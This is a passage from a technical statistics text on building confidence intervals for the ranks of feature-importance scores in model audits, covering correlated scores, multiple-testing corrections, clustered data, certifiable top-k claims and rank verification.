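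If the correlation is −0.5, the analyst declares a difference that the data do not support. With normal errors, a two-sided test at the 5% level then gives a false alarm about 11% of the time. The error rate is inflated even more at the stricter cut-offs used for multiple comparisons. At a one-sided cut-off of 0.0025, Holm's first cut-off for five features, the actual error rate is about 0.011, more than four times the intended rate.

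### Where the correlation comes from

If the rows are independent, the covariance between two global scores is the covariance between their base scores divided by n. The variances are also divided by n, so two global scores have the same correlation as their columns of base scores, and an analyst can calculate it from the table.

Importance scores are positively correlated when some observations produce large scores for many features. For example, several inputs in an unusual loan application can together move the prediction far from the average. Similarly, a prompt on which the loss is very sensitive to the activations can give many latents large attributions. If a sample happens to contain many such observations, many global scores rise together, and the gaps between them change less than the scores themselves.

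The same effect occurs when researchers compare language models on a shared set of questions, with questions as rows and models as columns. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, because models tend to agree on which questions are hard. If two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them this way reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

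SHAP can also produce negative correlation. For one observation, the signed SHAP values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, so any extra credit for one feature has to come from the others. Suppose that this total were the same for every observation, and that all p features had the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ with one another. The variance of the total would be zero:

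$$p\sigma^2+p(p-1)\rho\sigma^2=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=-\frac{1}{p-1}$$

With three features the correlation would be −0.5, and with seven about −0.17. In real data the total varies between observations, which raises the correlations.

Global scores usually average absolute SHAP values, and taking absolute values can reverse the sign of the correlation. In the earlier credit-scoring example, income added 25 points and debts subtracted 15, for a total of 10. For another applicant with the same total, income might add 35 points and debts subtract 25. Both absolute values are 10 points larger for the second applicant, although the signed values move in opposite directions. The fixed total alone does not determine the sign of the correlation, so an analyst has to check the table.

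The effect is certain when the scores are shares of a whole. In their study of opinion polls, Bazylik and colleagues use the fact that a respondent who chooses one party cannot choose another. If θ_j and θ_k are two parties' shares, the variance of the difference for one respondent is

$$\theta_j(1-\theta_j)+\theta_k(1-\theta_k)+2\theta_j\theta_k$$

In a poll where two parties have 40% and 30% support, the variance of the difference between their sample shares, multiplied by the sample size, is 0.69, whereas assuming independence would give 0.45. Party shares must sum to 100%, and converting each row of importance scores to percentages imposes a similar constraint.

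### Tests that allow for correlation

The paired t-test accounts for the correlation between two features' importance scores without estimating it separately, because it uses the sample variance of the row-by-row differences. That variance equals s_j² + s_k² − 2s_jk, where s_j² and s_k² are the sample variances of the two columns of scores and s_jk is their sample covariance.

The tests also depend on one another. The comparisons A–B and A–C both use A's score, so they have a correlation of 0.5 when the three scores are independent with equal variances. Holm's procedure remains valid under any dependence between the tests, as long as each paired test is valid by itself.

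This protection can reduce power. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) explain in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* that many strongly dependent tests carry only as much information as a smaller number of "effective" tests. In their extreme example, the tests form B independent blocks and every test in a block gives the same result, so a cut-off of about α/B would be enough. With 1,000 tests in 50 blocks and α at 5%, the cut-off could be 0.001 instead of Bonferroni's 0.00005.

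The min-P bootstrap, which Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described in 1993, estimates the dependence from the data. The analyst first makes an artificial table in which all features are tied, for example by subtracting each column's mean from its entries, which leaves the spread and the correlations unchanged. The analyst then draws n whole rows with replacement, repeats all the pairwise tests and records the smallest p-value. Doing this thousands of times shows how small the smallest p-value tends to be when there are no real differences.

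The adjusted p-value for the strongest result in the real data is the share of repetitions with a smallest p-value at least as low. For the next result, the analyst leaves out the hypothesis just considered and takes the smallest p-value among the rest. If p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎ are the sorted p-values, the adjusted values are

$$p_{(k)}^{\text{adj}}=\max_{i\le k}\;P_0\Bigl(\min_{h\ge i}P_{(h)}\le p_{(i)}\Bigr)$$

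Here P₀ is the probability when all features are tied, and P₍ₕ₎ is the p-value that the hypothesis in position h would have in a new sample. Taking the maximum keeps the adjusted p-values in their original order. Drawing whole rows keeps the correlations between features.

Every pair is tied in the artificial table, but only some pairs are tied in reality. A standard condition for the method, subset pivotality, requires the test results for the truly tied pairs to have the same joint distribution in both cases. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) justifies this condition for large samples in a regression setting. The condition is also plausible for paired t-tests, since subtracting the means does not change the spread of the differences.

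Meinshausen and colleagues prove that a permutation version of the method is close to the best possible single cut-off when the number of tests is very large. Their proof assumes that dependence is confined to small blocks of tests and that few null hypotheses are false. Feature rankings often violate both assumptions, because each feature takes part in p − 1 comparisons, which link all the pairs, and many features truly differ. So the theorem does not establish how much min-P can improve rank intervals.

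The R package csranks uses the same idea with a threshold on the differences instead of on the p-values. Chetverikov and colleagues start from the estimated scores and their covariance matrix, a table of all the variances and covariances. The program draws many sets of normal errors Z₁ to Z_p with those covariances. For each set it calculates the largest standardized difference:

$$\max_{j\ne k}\frac{|Z_j-Z_k|}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\sigma_k^2-2\sigma_{jk}}}$$

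The threshold is the value that this maximum exceeds in a fraction α of the draws. The analyst uses it in the same way as Tukey's threshold, but with standard errors that include the covariance. If all the covariances are zero, the two thresholds are equal.

The analyst has to supply the covariance matrix. In their example with PISA test scores, Chetverikov and colleagues enter only the variances and set every covariance to zero, which is reasonable because each country tests different students. Doing the same with feature scores would again assume that the scores are independent. The analyst should instead calculate the covariance matrix of the columns in the table of base scores and divide it by n. An outside auditor needs that table, because a bar chart with error bars does not show the covariances.

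*Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) supplies theory for this type of simulation. Under certain conditions, the largest of many correlated averages behaves approximately like the largest of normal variables with the same covariances. The analyst can run the simulation without computing the covariance matrix, by subtracting the column means, multiplying each row by its own random normal number and adding up the rows. Using the same number for every feature in a row preserves the correlations.

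These approximations can fail when scores are based on rare events. Bazylik and colleagues note that a bootstrap sample may contain no supporters of either of two small parties. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the standardized difference is infinite or undefined. In Greater Melbourne, their exact method gave the Green Party a marginal interval containing only rank 4, while the bootstrap intervals ran from 3 to 7. An SAE latent that scores zero on nearly every prompt could cause the same problem.

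Correlation often affects the standard errors more than the threshold. Suppose that all the scores have the same variance and the same positive correlation. Each score's error then has a part shared by all features and a part of its own. The shared part cancels in every difference, and dividing by the standard error removes the remaining change of scale. With five features, the threshold is therefore 2.73 whether the correlation is 0 or 0.9, compared with 2.81 for the Bonferroni correction. Nearly all the benefit comes from the smaller standard errors, which Holm's procedure with paired tests also uses.

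### Neuhof and Benjamini's simulation

Neuhof and Benjamini compared Holm's procedure, min-P and ICRanks, which assumes independent, normally distributed scores. They generated tables of normally distributed base scores with 10, 30 or 50 features and 100, 300 or 1,000 rows. The scores were either uncorrelated or had correlations of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, in separate pairs of features or equally across all features. They also varied the amount of noise and how close the true scores were, which made 486 conditions in total, and drew 100 samples for each.

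All three methods had almost 100% coverage, and their intervals differed noticeably in length only when the scores were correlated. When all features were equally correlated, Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals became shorter as the correlation rose, and their advantage over ICRanks grew with the noise. This makes sense because all three methods can separate most pairs when there is little noise.

Min-P gave only slightly shorter intervals than Holm's procedure, probably because shared errors cancelled. The cancellation would not have been exact, because the features in the simulation had unequal variances.

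The pattern of correlation also mattered, especially when the correlation was 0.9. With 50 features, correlation can reduce the standard error of all 1,225 comparisons if every feature is correlated with every other, but of only 25 if the features are correlated in separate pairs.

In simulations with SHAP values from trained models, ICRanks gave intervals about as short as Neuhof and Benjamini's. The model inputs were independent, which may have left little correlation between the scores. With XGBoost models and small samples, min-P gave longer intervals than Holm's procedure, and min-P's running time grows with the number of bootstrap samples. Holm's procedure is therefore a sensible default for lists of this size.

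The simulation did not include negative correlations, the case in which assuming independence is most dangerous. Negative correlation increases the variance of the difference between two scores, so the standard errors ICRanks uses would be too small. Its conservative thresholds might offset this error in some rankings, but an auditor could not rely on that. Some tests that examine only the top of a ranking also assume independent scores.

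### When the rows are related

All the methods so far assume the rows are independent. This assumption fails if the table contains several completions of one prompt, paraphrases of one question, prompts from one template or tokens from one document. Such a group of related rows is called a cluster.

Suppose that a table has G clusters of m rows each. For a given pair of features, let σ² be the variance of the row-by-row difference, and let r be the correlation between the differences in two rows of the same cluster. The average difference then has variance

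$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Gm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of rows by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent rows that would be equally informative. If an auditor writes 200 prompts from ten templates, 20 from each, and r is 0.3, the design effect is 6.7 and the prompts are as informative as about 30 independent ones. The usual standard error is then too small by a factor of about 2.6.

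Miller measured this effect with Anthropic's models on three tests that contain related questions. DROP asks several questions about each passage, and allowing for these clusters made the standard error of a model's score 3.05 times as large, so the variance was about nine times as large. The standard error ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same questions in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

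These ratios describe single models' scores, whereas a ranking depends on differences between models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates the design effect from paired differences between language models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For the third- and fourth-ranked models, the correlation within subjects was only 0.0002, but the design effect was still 1.19 because a subject contains about 860 questions on average. With only 14 subjects, this estimate was imprecise, and its 90% bootstrap interval ran from 1.00 to 1.64.

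Tokens are an especially poor substitute for independent rows. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) attributes correlations between activations at different tokens to latent features that persist through the text.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studied this persistence for individual SAE latents in two language models. After a latent became active, the model's activations stayed more aligned with its direction for some time. The alignment faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in texts that combined sentences from different documents. Some latents persisted much longer than others, so the same collection of tokens may have a different effective size for each latent. The size of the effect on a ranking is unknown, because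 the paper measured activations and attribution scores also depend on gradients.

Templates can change the ranking itself. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, scored the connections inside language models on 1,000 prompts for the same task, written with several templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates for one task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, fell into two groups. The most important connections overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. An average over all the prompts therefore depends on the mix of templates, and adding prompts from the same templates does not show which connections would rank highest under another template.

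An audit has to treat templates as clusters only if it makes a claim about the task in general, because the templates it uses are then a sample from all possible templates. If the claim concerns only those templates, they are a fixed part of the definition of the true score.

### Resampling whole clusters

The simplest fix is to average the rows within each cluster and run the paired tests on those averages. If the clusters are the same size, this doesn't change the global scores. Otherwise, the analyst has to decide whether to weight clusters or original rows equally, because the two choices define different true scores.

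Miller gives a formula that keeps the original rows. If d_ic is the difference between two scores in row i of cluster c, the standard error is

$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_i(d_{ic}-\bar d)\Bigr)^2}$$

Deviations in the same direction within a cluster add up before the squaring, which increases the standard error. Unrelated deviations tend to cancel, so the standard error stays close to the usual one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative, a mixed model that gives each cluster its own random shift. But in its simple form, the model assumes the same correlation within every cluster.

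For min-P or the largest standardized difference, the analyst can resample whole clusters instead of single rows. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. *MisleadQA* (2026), a study of six language models, draws 489 clusters with replacement, 10,000 times, and uses the same draws for every model. A feature ranking likewise needs the same draws for every feature, because separate draws would destroy the correlation between scores that the paired comparison depends on. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers both cluster resampling and Holm's correction for all pairwise comparisons, though it is meant for comparing language models.

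These repairs require enough clusters. Suppose that three templates supply two prompts each, and that one feature outscores another by 5 on both prompts from the first template, by 1 on both from the second, and by 3 on both from the third. The second prompt from each template adds no information, so the standard error should be that of three observations, 1.15. The usual formula for six rows gives 0.73, and Miller's clustered formula gives 0.94, which is better but still too small. Averaging within templates and using a t-test for three observations gives the right standard error, though with so few observations only a very large gap would be significant.

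*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that this downward bias affects both clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap, and that sets of test problems often come from only two to ten sources. Small-sample corrections help but still depend on the clusters in the sample.

Adding more rows from the same clusters does little to raise the effective sample size. In the example with ten templates, doubling the number of prompts to 400 would raise it only from about 30 to 31, and no number of prompts could raise it above 33. Spreading the original 200 prompts over 20 templates would raise it to 54.

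## Which claims about a top-k list can the intervals certify?

When an audit lists a model's k most important features, each feature's rank interval either lies entirely within the top k, lies entirely outside it, or crosses the cutoff after rank k. The auditor can use these intervals to make two lists, one of features that must be in the top k and one of features that could be.

### The inner set and the outer set

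The true top-k set, T_k, contains every feature whose best true rank l_j is at most k. If features tie at the cut, it has more than k members. The auditor does not know l_j but has an interval from L_j to U_j. The outer set O_k contains the features whose best possible rank is at most k, and the inner set I_k contains those whose worst possible rank is at most k:

$$O_k=\{j:L_j\le k\},\qquad I_k=\{j:U_j\le k\}$$

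With simultaneous intervals at level 1 − α, both sets come with a guarantee:

$$P\bigl(I_k\subseteq T_k\subseteq O_k\ \text{for every }k\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

To prove this, suppose that every interval contains its feature's whole rank-set, so that L_j ≤ l_j and u_j ≤ U_j. If feature j is truly in the top k, then L_j ≤ l_j ≤ k, so j is in the outer set. If j is in the inner set, then l_j ≤ u_j ≤ U_j ≤ k, so j is truly in the top k. Both lists are therefore correct whenever all the intervals are, and this happens with probability at least 1 − α.

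The outer half is Lemma 1 of Neuhof and Benjamini, who number ranks in the opposite direction, so their condition is that the interval's upper end is at least p − k + 1. Mogstad and colleagues present the outer set as a confidence set for the "τ-best", with τ in place of k. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) use both halves to rank language models.

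The five-feature example had the intervals A [1, 2], B [1, 3], C [2, 3], D [4, 4] and E [5, 5], which give these sets:

| k | Must be in the top k (inner set) | Could be in the top k (outer set) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B |
| 2 | A | A, B, C |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

For k = 3 the two sets are the same, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that A, B and C are the three most important features. For k = 2 the auditor can certify only A, and the other feature could be either B or C.

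It is certain which three features rank highest, but not in what order. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* makes the same point about uncertainty in the values at a tree's leaves. Two features may have no certain order even though both rank above a third. That is often enough for an audit that needs a dependable set of leading features.

*Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) measures how much of the order remains open by counting the complete rankings compatible with what the data establish. It starts from interval estimates of the scores, but the count works equally well with pairwise test results. Five features without ties have 120 possible orders, and the tests in the example leave three: ABCDE, BACDE and ACBDE. The top two are A and B in the first two orders, and A and C in the third.

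The outer set always includes the k features with the highest observed scores, because a paired t-test can place one feature above another only if the first has the higher observed score. For the same reason, the inner set never includes a feature outside the observed top k. An auditor who wants only the outer set still has to run every test, because finding the best possible ranks of five features takes all 20 one-sided tests, which also give the worst possible ranks. But some methods that test only for membership of the top k produce shorter lists.

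### The gap at the cut

The two sets differ when several features have true scores close to the cut. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), which ranks language models separately for each task, makes this precise for the case where every estimated score is within ε of the true one. If the k-th and (k + 1)-th true scores are more than 2ε apart, estimation error cannot reverse their order, so the observed top k is correct. If they are closer, any mistakes involve only items whose true scores lie within 2ε of the midpoint between those two scores.

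In the five-feature example, the observed gap between third and fourth place is 0.25, but the gap between second and third is only 0.03, so the top-2 list is harder to certify than the top-3 list.

A simulation by Fan, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons*, supports this. They ranked 60 items with evenly spaced true scores, using simulated choices of a favourite from groups of three. The outer sets for the true top 5, 10 and 15, at 95% confidence, averaged 8.8, 13.8 and 18.9 items. With about three times as many groups, they averaged 7.0, 12.0 and 17.0. The number of extra items depended on the amount of data and hardly at all on k.

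Features far from the cutoff are usually easy to place inside or outside the top k. Khosravi and Huo ranked 395 language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and stopped testing each model once they knew whether it was in the top three. This took 6.2% of the full evaluation. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, it took 31% of the full evaluation of those models.

More data cannot resolve a true tie at the cut. In the earlier example, five features have true scores of 6, 4, 3, 3 and 1. The two tied features share ranks 3 and 4, so both belong to the true top 3, which has four members. But a correct interval for either of them must include rank 4, so neither can be in the inner set for k = 3. With enough data, the outer set shrinks to four features and the inner set grows to two, and further data changes neither. For k = 2 or k = 4, the sets can coincide.

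### Choosing k after seeing the data

With simultaneous intervals, an auditor who planned to report the top two features can legitimately report the top three instead after noticing the large gap below the third. If all the intervals contain the true ranks, the inner and outer sets are correct for every k, including one the auditor chose because of the gap.

Al Mohamad and colleagues point out that the same intervals also show which items could hold each rank. In the example, the most important feature is A or B, the second is A, B or C, and the third is B or C. The 5% error probability covers all these statements together.

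For one feature named in advance, a marginal interval is enough to judge whether it belongs in the top k, for every k. But a claim about a list depends on many features' intervals. The outer set for the top 10 contains all ten true members only if each member's interval includes a rank of 10 or better. Marginal 95% intervals guarantee only a 50% chance of this, because each interval can fail in different samples.

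Choosing k after seeing the results makes this worse, because each k puts different features at the cut. An auditor who searches for the k with the cleanest list tends to pick a cut where chance errors make the features look well separated.

The auditor can choose k freely, but not the sample size. Suppose an auditor finds B and C unresolved, then keeps adding prompts and recomputing the intervals until the inner and outer sets agree. Each look adds another chance of a false result, and the auditor is likely to stop on one. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times as data arrived. Intervals from Holm's procedure at the 5% level led to at least one false statement in 30% of runs with one pairwise test and in 51% with another. With a single planned look, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

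Khosravi and Huo's intervals remain valid however often the analyst checks the results. For each ordered pair, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every new observation that the first item will outscore the second. If the first item is not truly better, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The method combines these bets over all pairs, and it erred in 1.6% of runs in the same simulation. It requires scores with known limits, such as 0 and 1. Gradient-based attributions have no natural limits, so an auditor who uses them should fix the number of rows beforehand.

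### Matching a claim to an endpoint

Each common audit claim requires a particular end of the interval to be on a particular side of the cut:

| Claim | What it requires | Five-feature example |
|---|---|---|
| X is among the k most important features | X's worst possible rank is at most k | A is in the top 2 |
| X is not among the k most important | X's best possible rank is greater than k | D is not in the top 3 |
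| Nothing outside this list is among the k most important | Every unlisted feature's best possible rank is greater than k | The list A, B, C contains the whole top 2 |
| These are exactly the k most important | The first condition for every listed feature and the second for every other | A, B and C are the top 3 |
| X fell in rank after the fix | X's best possible rank afterwards is a larger number than its worst possible rank before | Needs a second ranking |

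A lender needs the second claim to show that a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, is not a leading factor. A marginal interval is enough if the regulator names the attribute in advance, but not if the lender checks several attributes and reports the one with the best result.

The pairwise tests are a better check than the intervals on a claim that one feature is more important than another. In the example, the intervals for A and C overlap at rank 2, even though the tests placed A above C. An audit should therefore publish a list of the certified comparisons alongside the intervals. Khosravi and Huo note that if the tests place X above Y and Y above Z, the analyst can add X above Z to this list without increasing the probability of error, even if the direct comparison was undecided. The extra comparisons can also shorten the intervals.

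The claim about a fix involves two rankings, one for each version of the model, and either may contain an error. Two sets of 95% intervals are guaranteed to be correct together only 90% of the time. The simplest remedy is to compute each set at 97.5%, which gives 95% confidence in both together, even if both versions were scored on the same observations. If these intervals put X at [2, 4] before the fix and [6, 9] after it, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that X fell.

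Requiring that the two intervals not overlap is cautious, and a direct test might detect smaller changes. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) develops a test of whether an item has the same rank in two groups or periods. The test uses comparisons of items made by people or contests, so an auditor would have to adapt it to importance scores. If the test found no change, that would not prove that the rank stayed the same.

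Even a proven fall in rank may not mean that the fix reduced the feature's importance. If X scores 0.40 both before and after the fix, while two other features rise from 0.30 to 0.50, X drops two places. A developer who claims that the new model relies less on X should compare X's two scores on the same observations.

### What a wide interval means

Suppose a lending model has 40 inputs, an audit reports the top 10, and the applicant's age has the rank interval [3, 28]. Age is in the outer set but not in the inner set, so we can't tell from the data whether it is among the ten most important inputs. *Low Rank for Rank* puts such items in a third category, "unresolved", and an audit report needs the same category.

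It would be a mistake to read membership of the outer set as evidence that a feature belongs in the top 10. Fan and colleagues measured how often a test can exclude an item that does not belong. The test starts from the hypothesis that a named item is in the top 10 and rejects it if enough others are demonstrably better. In their simulation with 60 items and the smallest amount of data, the test excluded items at these rates:

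| True rank of the item | Share of runs in which the test excluded it from the top 10 |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 14.4% |
| 13 | 44.4% |
| 14 | 82.2% |
| 15 | 98.6% |

An item that was truly eleventh remained a possible member of the top 10 almost every time.

The opposite mistake, treating a feature's absence from the inner set as evidence that it is outside the top k, is more dangerous in an audit. A lender could write that there is "no evidence that age is among the ten leading factors" because age is not in the inner set. With a tiny sample, the lender could write this about any input, since the inner set is empty and the outer set contains every input. A regulator who accepted the claim would reward lenders for collecting less data. Showing that a feature is outside the top k requires the best rank in its interval to be greater than k, so whoever wants to clear the feature must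 collect enough observations.

Mogstad and colleagues describe a housing experiment in which this uncertainty affected real decisions. Researchers offered low-income families in Seattle and King County help moving to neighbourhoods with high upward mobility, defined as Census tracts whose estimated mobility was in the county's top third. Mogstad and colleagues found that a tract's place in this group may simply reflect statistical uncertainty. The estimates could not establish that the chosen tracts were among the best, though this does not show that they were poor choices.

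An interval's usefulness depends on where it lies as well as how wide it is. The 31 tied inputs in Neuhof and Benjamini's 118-input model all have the interval [88, 118], which is wide but excludes them all from the top 87. An interval of [10, 11] is much narrower but does not show whether an input is in the top 10.

### Rank and size of effect

A rank doesn't show how large a score is. In the bicycle-rental model, the intervals place Weather exactly sixth of seven inputs, but it still changes the predicted number of rentals by about 11 on average. Readers can't tell from the rank whether that is a lot, because that depends on how people use the predictions. In a model with many influential inputs, the sixth may matter nearly as much as the first.

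The number of inputs also affects a feature's rank. A developer who splits one strong input into several related ones may push a protected attribute from fifth place to eighth without changing how much the attribute affects anyone's prediction.

To certify that a feature has negligible influence, an auditor chooses the limit below which a score counts as negligible, then checks whether the upper confidence bound on the feature's score is below that limit. Zero is not a useful limit for mean absolute SHAP values, because an input that the model uses at all will normally score above zero.

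In the five-feature example, suppose that the scores of D and E each have a standard error of 0.02 and that the limit is 0.10. To bound all five scores at once with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction allows each a 1% error, which with 100 observations means adding 2.37 standard errors:

$$\text{D: }0.15+2.37\times0.02\approx0.197,\qquad \text{E: }0.05+2.37\times0.02\approx0.097$$

The rank intervals exclude both D and E from the top three, but E's influence is below the limit, while D's may be almost twice the limit. If the auditor had named E in advance, a bound for E alone would have been enough, and would have been lower, at about 0.083.

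These bounds apply to averages. A feature that changes the prediction by 5 points for one applicant in a hundred, and not at all for the others, has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05. An audit concerned with individual harm would also need to look at that applicant.

An audit that makes claims about both ranks and sizes also has to control their combined error. It can split the error between them, for example by computing the rank intervals and the score bounds at 97.5% each. Or it can use the Klein method's simultaneous score intervals for both, but the rank intervals will be wider. Splitting the error is probably better if the order of the features is the main question.

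### The claims behind a top-100 list

OpenAI's December 2025 latent-attribution study, a safety investigation, relies on a list of the 100 SAE latents with the largest attribution differences. Its main result is that this list contained more latents that could steer the model than a list chosen by activation difference. This result compares two observed lists, so it doesn't require any claim about the latents' true ranks.

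A reader could easily infer more from the list. Claiming that the "provocative" latent truly ranks first places it in the inner set for k = 1, which requires proof that it outranks each of the other 2 million or so latents. A reader might also conclude that no unlisted latent is among the 100 most important, but this outer-set claim holds only if every unlisted latent's best possible rank is greater than 100.

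The study does not make this second claim, but an audit that used the same procedure to search for every major cause of a behaviour would depend on it. To be 95% confident of testing the whole true top 100, auditors would have to steer with every latent in the outer set, which has at least 100 members and, with only 35 pairs of completions, could have far more.

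## Can an audit test only the top of the ranking and gain power?

Many audits report only the most important features, but simultaneous intervals require a correction for every pair, including pairs at the bottom of the ranking. In the five-feature example, this correction is why A's interval includes rank 2. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) uses rank verification, which tests only whether the top of an observed ranking is correct. The test comes from *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) and extends an argument in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016).

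### Why first place needs no correction for the number of features

Suppose feature A has the highest observed score and an auditor wants to claim that its true score is higher than every other feature's. The auditor tests A against each of the others and makes the claim only if every test is significant at level α. If the claim is false, at least one feature, say B, has a true score equal to or higher than A's. The auditor can then make the false claim only if the test of A against B gives a false positive, which has probability at most α. The other tests can only prevent the claim, so adding more of them cannot raise the probability of a false claim above α.

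Rank intervals lack this protection because each significant comparison shortens an interval on its own, so one false positive among 20 tests can make an interval wrong.

There is a second difficulty: the auditor chose to test A because it came first. In another sample B might have come first, and the auditor would have tested B. Hung and Fithian handle this by conditioning, which here means controlling the error rate separately among the samples in which A comes first, those in which B comes first, and so on. Only one feature comes first in any sample, so the overall error rate is a weighted average of these separate rates:

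$$P(\text{false claim})=\sum_j P(\text{false claim about }j\mid j\text{ comes first})\,P(j\text{ comes first})\le\alpha$$

Conditioning reduces power, and *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) explains why with an example of two features. The feature that comes first always has a one-sided p-value below 0.5, because its observed score is higher. If the two features are truly tied, this p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so it falls below 0.05 in 10% of samples. Doubling it, which gives the ordinary two-sided p-value, brings the error rate back to 5%.

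The same doubling is enough for any number of features if their scores are independent and normally distributed with equal standard errors. Sam Gutmann and Zakhar Maymin proved in 1987 that the auditor then needs only a two-sided test of the winner against the runner-up. Hung and Fithian extended the result to other kinds of data, such as polls. In a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, 276 chose Donald Trump and 214 chose Ted Cruz. If the two had equal support, a split of their 490 votes at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.006. This verifies Trump's first place without a correction for the number of other candidates.

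Hung and Fithian also describe a study in which researchers asked 20 schoolchildren which of seven values they most hoped to embody. Eight chose fame and five chose benevolence. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.006 for fame's first place, but they had compared its share with one in seven. Comparing fame with benevolence, the runner-up, gives a p-value of 0.58. An auditor would make the same mistake by concluding that the leading feature ranks first after showing only that its score is above average.

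The test cannot be made more lenient if features can tie exactly. Hung and Fithian argued that with p features the level could rise from α to αp/(p − 1), because the truly best feature ranks first in the sample with probability at least 1/p. Sood gives a counterexample in which two features truly tie for first place and the rest are far behind. Whichever of the two ranks first in the sample, it is false to claim that it is strictly the most important, and the original test already makes that claim with probability α.

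### The truncated-normal p-value

When standard errors differ, the runner-up may not be the hardest score to rule out as the true winner. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with five normally distributed scores. The score with the slightly highest true value has a much larger standard error than the others, and in their sample it ranks below third. The top two scores are precise and far apart relative to their errors, so a test between them gives a p-value of 0.000000002 and verifies the wrong winner. Their own test, which compares the winner with all the others, gives a p-value of 0.42. Testing only the runner-up at the 5% level gives a wrong answer here in at least 34.4% of samples.

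Let x₁ be the highest observed score, x_j the score of another feature, and σ₁ and σ_j their standard errors. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the p-value for feature 1 against feature j is

$$p_{1j}=\frac{Q\bigl((x_1-m_j)/s_j\bigr)}{Q\bigl((c_j-m_j)/s_j\bigr)},\qquad w_j=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2},\qquad m_j=x_1-w_j(x_1-x_j),\qquad s_j^2=w_j\sigma_1^2$$

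where c_j is the larger of m_j and the highest score among the remaining features.

Suppose that features 1 and j are truly tied, and that all the other scores are fixed, along with a weighted sum of x₁ and x_j (the plain sum if their standard errors are equal). Only the split of that sum between the two features can then vary. Without selection, x₁ would follow a normal distribution with mean m_j and standard deviation s_j. But the auditor runs this test only when feature 1 comes first, which requires x₁ to be above c_j, so the distribution is cut off below c_j. The p-value is the share of the remaining distribution above the observed x₁.

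The auditor calculates p₁ⱼ for every other feature and uses the largest. For the runner-up, c_j equals m_j, so the denominator is 0.5 and the formula doubles the one-sided p-value.

### Verifying an order or a set

Goldwasser and colleagues build two procedures from this test. One verifies an order from the top down. If the first feature passes, the auditor tests the second against every feature below it, then the third, always at the same level α, and stops at the first failure. The procedure returns the number of verified ranks, which may be zero.

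The repeated tests need no correction because the claims are nested. If the observed order is correct for the first two places but wrong at the third, every claim about the first three or more places is false. The auditor can make one of these false claims only by passing the test for third place, which happens with probability at most α. The place where the order first goes wrong varies from sample to sample, so Hung and Fithian also condition on the observed order.

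The other procedure verifies a top-k set without ordering its members. The auditor fixes k before seeing the data and tests each of the k leading features against each feature outside the list. If every test is significant, the auditor can report the list as the true top-k set.

### The five-feature example again

The five features have mean scores of 0.50, 0.43, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and every difference has a standard error of 0.03. If the scores are independent with equal variances, each has a standard error of about 0.021. For A against B, m is 0.465, halfway between their scores, and s is 0.015. The numerator is Q(2.33) = 0.0098, so the p-value is 0.0098/0.5, or about 0.02. The p-values against C, D and E are far smaller, so A passes at the 5% level. The auditor can state that A is the most important feature, even though the simultaneous interval for its rank was [1, 2].

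The next test compares B with C, D and E. B leads C by only one standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.32, so the procedure stops with one verified rank.

The comparison between A and B has a one-sided p-value of about 0.01 in every analysis of these data. What changes is the cut-off, which depends on the question:

| Question | One-sided cut-off for A against B | Is A first? |
|---|---|---|
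| How low could A rank? (auditor named A in advance) | 0.05 | yes |
| Is the feature that came first truly first? | 0.025 | yes |
| Which ranks could each of the five features hold? | 0.0042 | undecided |

The test also gives 95% confidence that A's true score exceeds every other by at least 0.07 − 1.96 × 0.03, or about 0.011.

The auditor gains this power by giving up the intervals for all the other features. The simultaneous intervals placed D exactly fourth and E exactly fifth, but the order procedure stops before it reaches them. A lender who has to show that a protected attribute is not among the leading factors could use verification only if the whole top-k list passed. If the list fails, the auditor learns nothing about which features might belong in it, while simultaneous intervals still provide the inner and outer sets.

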